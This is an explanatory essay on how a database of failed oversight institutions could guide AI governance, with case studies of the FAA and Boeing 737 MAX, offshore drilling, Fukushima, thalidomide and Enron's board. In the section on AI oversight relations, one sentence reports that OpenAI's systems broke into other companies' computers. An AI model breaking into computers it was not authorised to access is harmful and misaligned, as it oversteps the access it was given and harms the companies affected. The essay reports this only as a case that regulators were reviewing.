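# Databases of failed oversight institutions as a guide for AI governance

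## What a database of oversight failures would contain and who would use it

A database of oversight failures would collect cases in which a body charged with checking another stopped doing so, or tried and failed. For example, regulators have come to serve the industries they policed, executives have overruled the boards that supervised them, and armies have escaped civilian control. People who design oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar arrangements, but they usually consult these cases one at a time. A database would record the cases in a common form so that readers could compare them.

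Cigarette regulation in the United States is one example. States have broad legal powers over public health, and some tried to respond forcefully to the harm from smoking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recounts how weaker federal regulation preempted their efforts, meaning that it took legal precedence over them. The states were still responsible for protecting public health, but they could no longer use their powers to do so on this matter. At critical points in the debate, tobacco companies also drowned out independent research that linked smoking to lung cancer.

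Here each state is an overseer, the body charged with checking another, and the tobacco companies are the overseen party. An oversight failure is an episode in which an overseer with a formal duty to check a party stops doing so, or tries and fails. If a company breaks a promise that nobody had the job of enforcing, it may have behaved badly, but no overseer has failed. The literature often describes two forms of failure, regulatory capture and override. In regulatory capture, an industry turns its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In an override, the overseen party defeats a decision that was supposed to bind it.

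A negative case is an episode in which oversight could have failed in the same way but held. Bommasani and colleagues briefly describe seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation as areas where rules worked. Any of these might serve as a negative case for tobacco if a researcher could show that the regulated industry had similar reasons and means to resist.

### Formal and real authority

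Economists have a standard way to describe the gap between holding a power and being able to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

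Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as its management. The agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The principal decides how much effort to spend on her own enquiry. With probability *E* she learns what every project would yield and picks her favourite. Otherwise she learns nothing, and if the agent is informed (probability *e*) she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is

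*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from her preferred project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her enquiry. The agent has real authority whenever she is uninformed and he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. To take invented numbers, suppose a board gets to the bottom of one proposal in five and management gets to the bottom of nine in ten. Management's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions, although the board never gave up its right to refuse.

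In Aghion and Tirole's model, several conditions shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded principal, urgent decisions, and multiple superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Such conditions are useful to a database because researchers can look for them in historical records.

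The model also shows why deference alone is poor evidence of failure. When the two parties want nearly the same thing (*α* close to 1), approving the agent's proposals without checking them does the principal little harm and encourages the agent to take initiative. The model does not cover overseers who lack the power to enforce their decisions, because its principal can always overrule the agent once she is informed. When an army ignores an order, or an industry gets its regulator's powers cut, the overseer may understand the situation and still be unable to act.

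*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies the distinction to organisations that use AI. It proposes that formal governance can grow while operational authority weakens, because organisations build complex oversight structures around opaque systems they buy from outside. A list of failures could illustrate this idea, but testing it would also require records of well-governed organisations.

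### What a database adds to a shelf of histories

A database begins with a stated population, such as every national financial regulator between 1950 and 2020, and a rule for which episodes to include. A collection of histories, by contrast, reflects what interested their authors and what the archives allowed. The database describes every episode in the same fields, using codes that mean the same thing across cases. The codes come from a taxonomy, which is a set of categories with stated rules for assigning cases to them.

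If a database doesn't state which population its cases come from, a lack of entries can look like good conduct. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety conduct of AI labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models), keeps a page of "integrity incidents" at those labs. Its maintainer warned readers not to judge a lab by the length of its section, because OpenAI and Anthropic make more public commitments and so have more to break. The maintainer knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from matters personal to Elon Musk, because the company never talked about safety.

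A blank record for a database of oversight failures might look like this.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Case and dates | Name, start, end |
| Source of the case | The list it came from and the inclusion rule it met |
| Overseer | The body with the duty to check |
| Overseen party | The body under that duty |
| Formal authority | The statute, charter clause or order, with its wording |
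| Matter at issue | The decision or conduct that called for a check |
| Overseer's action | None, attempted, completed |
| Outcome | Failed, held, mixed, unknown |
| Route of failure | A code from the taxonomy, or "none" for a negative case |
| Prior conditions | Information gap, overload, urgency, several superiors, dependence on the overseen party: yes, no or unknown for each |
| Evidence | A source and passage for every entry above |
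| Coders | Each reader's separate entries, then the agreed version |

The database has to record "unknown" separately from "no". The codebook in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) has a good rule for this when coding laws. If a law does not specify which event triggers a duty to report, the coder writes "Not specified" instead of guessing.

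In the record for tobacco, the overseer, the party and the outcome are easy to fill in, but the route is harder. Preemption by a weaker federal rule counts as regulatory capture only if the industry's efforts made that rule weak, and a coder would need evidence that they did. One reader might enter "capture" and another "loss of jurisdiction", and both could defend the choice. The record therefore keeps each reader's entry, so that a researcher can calculate coder agreement, which is how much more often than chance independent readers put the same case in the same category.

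### Warning, explaining and predicting

People might use a collection of failures to warn designers of what can go wrong, to explain why it goes wrong, or to predict where it will. They often conflate these uses, though the three need quite different evidence.

Of the database's uses, warning requires the least evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, even if the researcher chose the case because it ended badly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics often object that the two technologies differ too much, but Hatz replies that such analogies can still be useful, including as cautionary lessons about approaches that failed. However, a warning doesn't show how likely a failure is, and a designer can't guard equally against everything that has ever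 happened.

To explain a failure, a researcher needs evidence for the steps that led to it and cases where the outcome was different. Chatham House, the London policy institute, compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concluded that the financial response succeeded because four conditions held at once: harm to all major economies, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the causes, and concentrated authority. The international response to COVID-19 went badly, so the comparison includes a different outcome. But because the four conditions occurred together, a researcher cannot tell from three cases which of them caused the success.

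Predicting oversight failures requires a count of all the overseers that could have failed, including those that didn't. Suppose that 40 of 50 captured regulators were funded by industry fees, and that 760 of 950 uncaptured regulators were too. The capture rate would be 5% both among fee-funded regulators (40 of 800) and among the rest (10 of 200). Fee funding would therefore not predict capture, though a database of only the 50 captured regulators would suggest that it did.

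Bommasani and colleagues list case comparison as a way "to predict potential outcomes in new domains", but their own cases (the internet, consumer products and energy) are better suited to warning about missed chances than to prediction. They chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so the cases don't show how often such chances are missed. They also state that they are not claiming AI companies share the motives or the path of tobacco and oil companies.

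### The oversight relations in AI

The definitions fit at least three relations in AI.

- **Board and lab executives.** Directors may have the right to dismiss a chief executive while depending on that executive's staff for nearly everything they know about the models.
- **Regulator and lab.** After OpenAI's systems broke into other companies' computers, a group of 15 Republican attorneys general warned the lab of a possible breach of the law and ordered it to preserve its records of the incidents, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August 2026.
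- **Legislature or court, and a government or army that uses AI.** The state remains legally accountable for military action, as *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out, but it increasingly relies on companies for models and computing power, so a legislature that wants to check its army may find part of the answer with a supplier.

### Who would use it

Drafters of laws would want to know which provisions made oversight succeed or fail. A record would be useful to them if it identified a clause to copy or avoid. For example, in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, industry-funded organisation to test the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Anyone writing its charter would want to know how earlier industry-funded overseers fared, and which rules on appointments or funding distinguished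 those that succeeded from those that failed.

A lab's board needs to know which warning signs appear before a confrontation, such as board papers that arrive too late to read, and which powers earlier boards regretted giving up. It has less use for statutes.

Auditors need database entries that give them something to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts six failures from before the current wave of AI into four recurring modes and matches each mode with a control that would have interrupted the incident. The Boeing 737 MAX, where one sensor fed the flight-control software, falls under "single point of failure". The matching control forbids any consequential action based on a single unverified input, and an auditor can check whether that control is in place. These are failures of systems and their management, though, and it is harder to draw a checklist from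 cases where an overseer was defeated.

A checklist is also only as good as the rules behind it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a site called Watchtower that tracks AI labs' changes to their safety policies and breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's Gallagher describes how Anthropic kept a detailed voluntary policy and wrote a less detailed document to satisfy California's SB 53, which the evaluation organisation METR includes in its summary of current rules for AI labs. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the less detailed document would probably find that it complied. So the record needs the wording of the rule as well as a verdict on whether anyone broke it.

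Insurers are the most demanding users. To set a price, they must predict losses, so they need to know how often failures occur and how large the losses are among a known number of similar organisations. A collection that serves drafters and boards very well could be of little use to insurers.

### What exists for AI so far

As of December 2026, no public database of AI oversight failures appears to combine a stated population, coded outcomes and negative cases, though several projects have built parts of one.

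The closest existing work is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team used these meetings and earlier literature to develop a taxonomy of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door between public office and industry, and retaliation against whistleblowers. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles separately and marked the mechanisms they found. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same mechanisms for 35. Exact matches are hard to reach with so many labels, but 35 complete misses is a lot for readers who had helped to write the categories. They settled their differences by discussion, dropped labels they could not agree on, and ended with 249 instances.

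The same study shows how much the inclusion rule can change the picture of how companies exert influence. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%, respectively.

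Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how far capture occurs or what causes it. Each record is a news article, which need not show that a regulator changed course. A company can use some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining of unfair rules, without affecting its overseer. The team labelled 11 Reuters articles "no capture", but an article that reports none of these mechanisms is not a negative case, because it need not describe an overseer that resisted pressure.

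*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) started from harms, using automated keyword coding to judge whether 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database showed signs that companies had met nine duties under European and American frameworks. The database is a public catalogue whose numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The EU's monitoring duty was at least partly met in 87.5% of the incidents caught by a company's own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of those found by outsiders. However, companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the incidents, and part of the gap comes from the coding rule, which used the method of detection as one of its inputs for the monitoring duty. The codes also cover only what companies did, so they don't record whether a regulator tried to act and lost.

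Other collections cover a single company or older industries. The OpenAI Files gathers concerns about one lab's governance and leadership and, according to The Tech Oversight Project's 2025 announcement, documents hundreds of sources. Fortune (2025) quotes a description of it as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of such concerns, but because it covers only one lab, it can't be used to compare that lab with others. A report from the Institute for Security and Technology draws on eleven cases of past compliance failures in fields such as nuclear power and finance.

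Two projects record oversight arrangements whether or not they have failed. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and described each using the same fields, including how far a person can alter the system's output and whether the check on it comes from habit, company policy or law. They sent more than 80 invitations and recruited partly through personal networks, so organisations with something to hide are probably missing. Schwab and colleagues catalogue 101 legal and policy instruments and 144 governing bodies in 20 jurisdictions, with each body's mandate and enforcement powers. Their dataset contains no failures, but a researcher could use the 144 bodies as a population to follow, recording each year whether oversight failed.

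## Case studies of captured regulators

A case study can show whether a company's pressure changed a regulator's decision if investigators obtain internal documents and trace the decision from the company's first plan to the regulator's signature. News reports seldom show this. Scholars disagree widely about how much proof is needed to call such a change capture.

### From Stigler to a stricter test

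The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Because the state can tax and forbid, which no company can do, an industry with political influence can ask it for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and legally enforced prices. Barriers are often worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

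To illustrate the theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. He predicted each state's limit from the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a railway haul, and the share of highways with a good surface. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railway hauls were long and so faced less competition from trucks. The three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The correlations don't show what the railways did to get the limits they wanted. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are a more direct clue to railway influence, because they allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the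 trains.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated it with him ever since. Later economists examined the regulator itself. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this work, including models with a legislature, an agency and a firm. In a typical version, the agency may learn that the firm's costs are low, which the legislature can't see. The firm profits if the agency keeps quiet, so it will offer favours, such as a future job, worth up to that profit. The legislature can respond by rewarding honest reports or by reducing the firm's profit from the agency's silence. The theory was more developed than the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture, which Dal Bó called "scarce".

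Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, blame loose standards of proof. Stigler had recommended deducing the purpose of a law from its effects, but almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They speak of capture only where the industry turned regulation its way repeatedly and on purpose, so a researcher who alleges it must do three things:

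1. State a standard of the public interest that others could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Many accusations of capture fail on the third requirement. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records an interested party's prediction and doesn't show that the commission did what he expected. The first requirement is also hard to meet. Engstrom (2013) stresses that an accusation of capture requires working out what a regulator serving the public would have done.

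Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify keeping the regulation. Capture is weak while *B* − *K* − *C* is at least *η*, and strong once it falls below. If a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60 and *η* is zero, capture is weak when it causes a loss of 15 and strong when the loss is 50. Repair makes sense for weak capture, but strong capture may justify scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency.

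The airlines Stigler described wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think a different form of capture is now more common. They call it corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They also discuss cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does, and Carpenter and Moss require the same proof of intent for it. Any of the failures below that count as capture would be corrosive capture.

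### Testing an explanation within one case

Process tracing tests an explanation of a single case against evidence for each step of the supposed causal chain. The researcher asks what traces a step should have left and how surprising those traces would be if the explanation were wrong. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the standard tests in his 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*.

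| Test | If researchers find the evidence | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation gains a little | It loses a little |
| Hoop | It survives, with a modest gain | It is almost ruled out |
| Smoking gun | It gains strong support | It loses a little |
| Doubly decisive | It gains strong support and its rivals fail | It is almost ruled out |

Bayes' rule gives the reasoning behind the table. The odds that an agency was captured, after a piece of evidence *E* comes to light, are the earlier odds multiplied by

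*P*(*E* | captured) / *P*(*E* | not captured)

Suppose that an agency is as likely as not to be captured, and that investigators would find a certain kind of memo in 20% of captured agencies but only 1% of others. Looking for the memo is a smoking-gun test. Finding one multiplies the odds of capture by 20 and raises the probability from 50% to about 95%, while finding none lowers it only to 45%, since most captured agencies wouldn't have left such a memo. Looking for regular private meetings with the industry is a hoop test if they occur in, say, 95% of captured agencies and 50% of others. Evidence of meetings raises the probability from 50% to only 66%, but reliable evidence that there were none lowers it to 9%.

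Many of the mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues listed, such as lobbying and the revolving door, are weak evidence of capture ("straws in the wind" on this scale), because honest regulators also meet lobbyists and hire people from industry.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft carried new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

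The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, the committee's investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews, and they blamed "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Readers can still check the documents against a stricter definition of capture than the committee used.

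**A standard of the public interest.** Compliance with the rules is not an adequate standard here, because the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A better standard comes from FAA guidance, which assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds when a flight-control system of this kind activates by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". A regulator that put safety first and knew of this test would have demanded a redesign or much better training.

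If the FAA was captured, it must have given way to Boeing on something it understood. The capture theory has trouble passing this hoop test in the case of MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority, but Boeing had real authority because it had the information.

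Other decisions look more like capture. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew-alerting system, common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, would be impractical and too expensive for the MAX. FAA officials also documented cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging, although the committee's main example concerns lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787.

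**Industry intent and action.** The committee found a document showing that Boeing wanted less scrutiny. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a strong motive, since it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. The document doesn't establish capture, however, because companies also hide things from regulators they haven't captured, and have more reason to do so.

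Delegation makes it harder to say what the FAA knew. The agency lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check compliance on its behalf. One of them agreed to the 2013 plan. At least four knew of the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another raised the danger of faulty sensor readings in 2016, but colleagues discounted the concern and it never reached the agency. If these representatives count as part of the FAA, then some of the overseer's own staff knew of the test and the sensor concern while employed by Boeing. A coder filling in the "overseer" field has to decide whether to count them, and that decision partly settles whether the FAA was captured.

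The committee also cites a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and a later draft survey, in which 43% of responding FAA employees thought the agency delegated too much. These results are weak evidence of capture, since an agency that was badly managed but not captured could produce similar answers.

Policies that favour an industry can have causes other than capture, including laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. For the FAA, the strongest alternative explanations are thin resources and poor procedures. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the engineers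 overseeing Boeing struggled to combine that work with certification, and that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft models. These weaknesses can explain why nobody at the agency pieced together what MCAS had become. They explain much less well why managers reversed findings that their experts had already made, because letting a finding stand requires no additional engineers.

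Capture therefore explains the overrulings well, but it isn't needed to explain the approval of MCAS, where concealment and delegation to Boeing's own staff are enough. A later investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" tests of pilot reactions while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft. This makes it harder to dismiss claims of the agency's closeness to Boeing as partisan, but the finding concerns events after the crashes and can't explain the original approval.

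### Offshore drilling and nuclear power

The Minerals Management Service leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a vast oil spill, commentators called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. A month after the explosion, a report by the Interior Department's inspector general described inspectors in Louisiana who had taken gifts from companies, and one who had inspected a firm's platforms while negotiating a job with it. But these inspectors worked in a different district from the one responsible for BP's well, and much of the conduct was several years old, so the report is weak evidence about the disaster.

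The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, put more weight on the agency's design. The goal of raising lease revenue conflicted with safety, and staff lacked the money and training to keep up with deepwater drilling. The rules didn't require a negative-pressure test, the check on the well's seal that the crew misread on the day of the blowout, so inspectors would have had no say over it even if they had enforced every rule.

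The commission also described how industry and sceptical political appointees delayed or blocked stronger safety rules over many years, which is the sort of action that Carpenter and Moss require. But the appointees were not industry employees, and the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that much of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of his chapter, these voters and legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. An agency that Congress expects to raise money from drilling will favour drilling even if no company asks it to. In this case, the agency's mandate and lack of expertise explain more than capture does, though the delayed safety rules are a partial exception.

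The evidence for capture is stronger in Japan. The meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant followed the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, but an independent commission of the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made in its July 2012 report. It blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

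Two of the commission's findings bear on the tests. First, the agency and TEPCO had understood since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power. Yet the agency issued no order, though it knew that TEPCO had taken no adequate measures. It therefore passes the hoop test that the FAA failed on MCAS, because it knew of the danger and gave way. Second, when another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the operators to draft the reasons for not requiring this. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for that request, although a regulator that lacked the expertise to write such a document might have seen nothing wrong with asking.

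The commission found that the regulators lacked expertise, partly because officials moved regularly between posts. That helps explain why they depended on the operators, but not why they left a known danger alone. The mandate to promote nuclear power is a stronger alternative to capture as an explanation, since it would have pushed officials the same way without any lobbying. However, the commission also recorded that the electricity companies lobbied through their trade federation against rules that might have forced changes to existing reactors or helped opponents in court. So all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements have some support. But because the promotional ministry and the companies wanted much the same outcome, it isn't possible to tell from the record how much each was to blame.

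TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company did not give the regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

### Thalidomide and the regulator that held

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Nobody had yet linked the drug to the severe birth defects it caused in an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

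The conditions favoured Merrell. Under a 1938 law, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. A handful of medical officers handled hundreds of applications a year. Merrell had planned its launch for March 1961 and stood to lose money with each delay.

Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found the evidence of safety inadequate. In November 1960, just before the 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which stopped the countdown. The company sent more material, which she also found incomplete. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after long use of the drug. In May she wrote to Merrell that it appeared to have known of this problem without disclosing it frankly,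 and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Merrell's representatives contacted the FDA about 50 times, by Kelsey's account, and some complained to her superiors, who did not overrule her. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects, and its manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Kelsey had repeatedly found the application incomplete, but the FDA had never formally refused it. The law left the company to supply what was missing.

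The same tests apply to successful resistance. The FDA must have faced real pressure, and the 50 contacts pass that hoop test. Its reasons for delay must also predate the public scandal, because otherwise the agency was only following the news. The letter of May 1961 comes close to a smoking gun, since Kelsey asked about pregnancy six months before Lenz's warning. She asked because the nerve damage made her wonder what the drug might do to a fetus, not because she had predicted birth defects. Luck also played a part, since the FDA might have approved the drug before anyone learned that it caused birth defects if Merrell had submitted better studies of adult patients.

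The FDA of 1960 was not an especially clean agency either. Henry Welch, the head of its antibiotics division, resigned that year after Senate investigators revealed that he had earned more than $280,000 from journals that depended on the drug industry. That spring, the FDA had also let Merrell sell MER/29, a cholesterol drug, despite doubts among its reviewers. MER/29 caused cataracts, and Merrell later pleaded no contest to charges involving false data. The FDA's oversight of Merrell therefore failed in one case and succeeded in another, under the same law and within the same year. Neither a thin budget nor the agency's mandate can explain the difference. Kelsey's persistence and her superiors' support might explain it, as might the nerve-damage reports, since the MER/29 reviewers had no equivalent evidence. A database that coded whole agencies as "captured" or "not captured" would lose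 this comparison, so its entries should be individual decisions.

Even the thalidomide decision only partly protected patients. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which didn't then require FDA approval. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, including some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. No overseer failed in Merrell's trials, because none had a duty to check them. Congress created that duty in October 1962, when it also ended automatic approval.

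### What official inquiries can and cannot establish

Official inquiries are the best source for the middle steps of a causal chain because their investigators can demand documents and question people. They can establish the order of events to within an hour, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did for the MCAS redesign and the request to change the manual. The committee still said it was unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the two, since their timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

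Proving intent, Carpenter and Moss's third requirement for capture, usually takes internal records, which tend to come out only after a disaster. This skews a database of cases, because a captured regulator whose industry has avoided disaster will look clean if nobody has read its emails. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some captured agencies, and they consider false accusations the more common error at present.

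Inquiries also provide little evidence of how often the same conditions did no harm. The FAA delegated checks to manufacturers on many aircraft, and the Department of Transportation OIG credits the agency with a historically excellent safety record. Many of those certifications may also have involved representatives under pressure and managers who sided with the company, but investigators who start from a disaster don't learn whether they did. Process tracing can't fully make up for this, because the strength of every test depends on *P*(*E* | not captured), the chance of finding the same evidence at an agency that hasn't been captured, and investigators of a disaster have to guess that number. To estimate it, a researcher would have to select ordinary certifications at random and read their files as closely as the House committee read Boeing's, probably without the power to demand those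 files.

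## Case studies of boards overridden by executives

A company's board can usually dismiss the person it oversees, which few regulators can do. The law often requires only a majority vote. Yet some boards never use this power, and others use it and then have to back down, because they depend on the chief executive and his supporters for much of what keeps the company running.

### Why a board may be unable to act

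Outside directors typically meet a few times a year and get most of their knowledge of the company from its managers. A chief executive who expects directors to use bad news against him has a reason to hold back some of it, so a board may lack evidence when it needs it most. Directors also can't run the company themselves, so if employees would follow the chief executive to a rival, dismissing him could destroy what the board is supposed to protect. Investors can add to the pressure by withholding money the company needs until the board gives way.

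*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) explains how a successful chief executive can weaken the board's oversight of him long before any confrontation. In the model, the directors estimate his ability from the company's results, then bargain with him over his pay and who will fill board vacancies. He prefers directors who are reluctant to investigate him, because an investigation could lead to his dismissal. The resulting board decides how closely to investigate his ability, then keeps or replaces him.

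His bargaining power comes from how able he seems compared with possible successors. Let *a* be the directors' current estimate of his ability, on a scale where an average successor scores zero. Investigating him would change the estimate to *m*, and they would replace him if *m* fell below zero. The investigation is therefore worth

(average of max(*m*, 0)) − max(*a*, 0)

As an invented example, suppose *m* is normally distributed around *a* with a standard deviation of 1. The investigation is worth 0.40 if the chief executive seems no better than a successor (*a* = 0), 0.08 if *a* = 1, and less than 0.01 if *a* = 2. Directors with a star chief executive gain little from checking on him and would lose a lot if he left, so they defer to him on appointments.

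The model predicts that boards become less independent as a chief executive succeeds and stays on, and more independent after poor results. Researchers could test this with a database that recorded the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took office. The model is less suited to an AI lab whose board cares about safety as well as profit, because it treats ability as a single quantity and so cannot represent a chief executive who is excellent at raising money but careless about safety. It also assumes that a dismissal takes effect once the board has voted for it.

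### Enron's board and consent without scrutiny

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had run private partnerships, known as LJM, that bought assets from Enron and appeared to take on some of its risks. The deals improved Enron's reported results, but they put Fastow on both sides of the negotiations.

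Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement did Enron no harm. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the board approved three waivers of this rule for Fastow, in June 1999, October 1999 and October 2000. The subcommittee obtained more than a million pages of documents by subpoena and interviewed 13 directors. The directors received the first proposal by fax three days before a special telephone meeting. In that meeting, which lasted less than an hour, they also considered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. A specialist at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had privately asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a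 scheme.

Enron's board set up controls but barely used them. In February 2000 its Audit Committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on one page describing eight LJM deals in ten words or fewer each. In October 2000 another committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, the director responsible, didn't want to start gossip by naming Fastow, so he twice asked an Enron official for the outside income of all senior officers. He never received the figures and let the matter drop.

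The directors told the subcommittee that managers and Andersen had hidden the truth from them. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the board's own inquiry, partly supports this defence. Herbert Winokur had chaired the committee that reviewed the second and third partnerships, and the judgements on the board's conduct are by William Powers and Raymond Troubh alone. Their chapter on the board, reprinted for law students in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), lists what managers withheld. For example, Fastow told a committee in May 2000 that he expected LJM2, the second partnership, to earn about 18% a year on its investments, but by October he was showing its investors a projection of 51%. Powers and Troubh could not compel anyone to testify, and Fastow declined to discuss most of the matters they were investigating.

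The directors also ignored information that had not been concealed from them. The same committee heard in May 2000 that LJM2 had brought Enron more than $2 billion in six months, and that Fastow was spending three hours a week on the partnerships. According to the Senate subcommittee, no director asked how he managed this in so little time.

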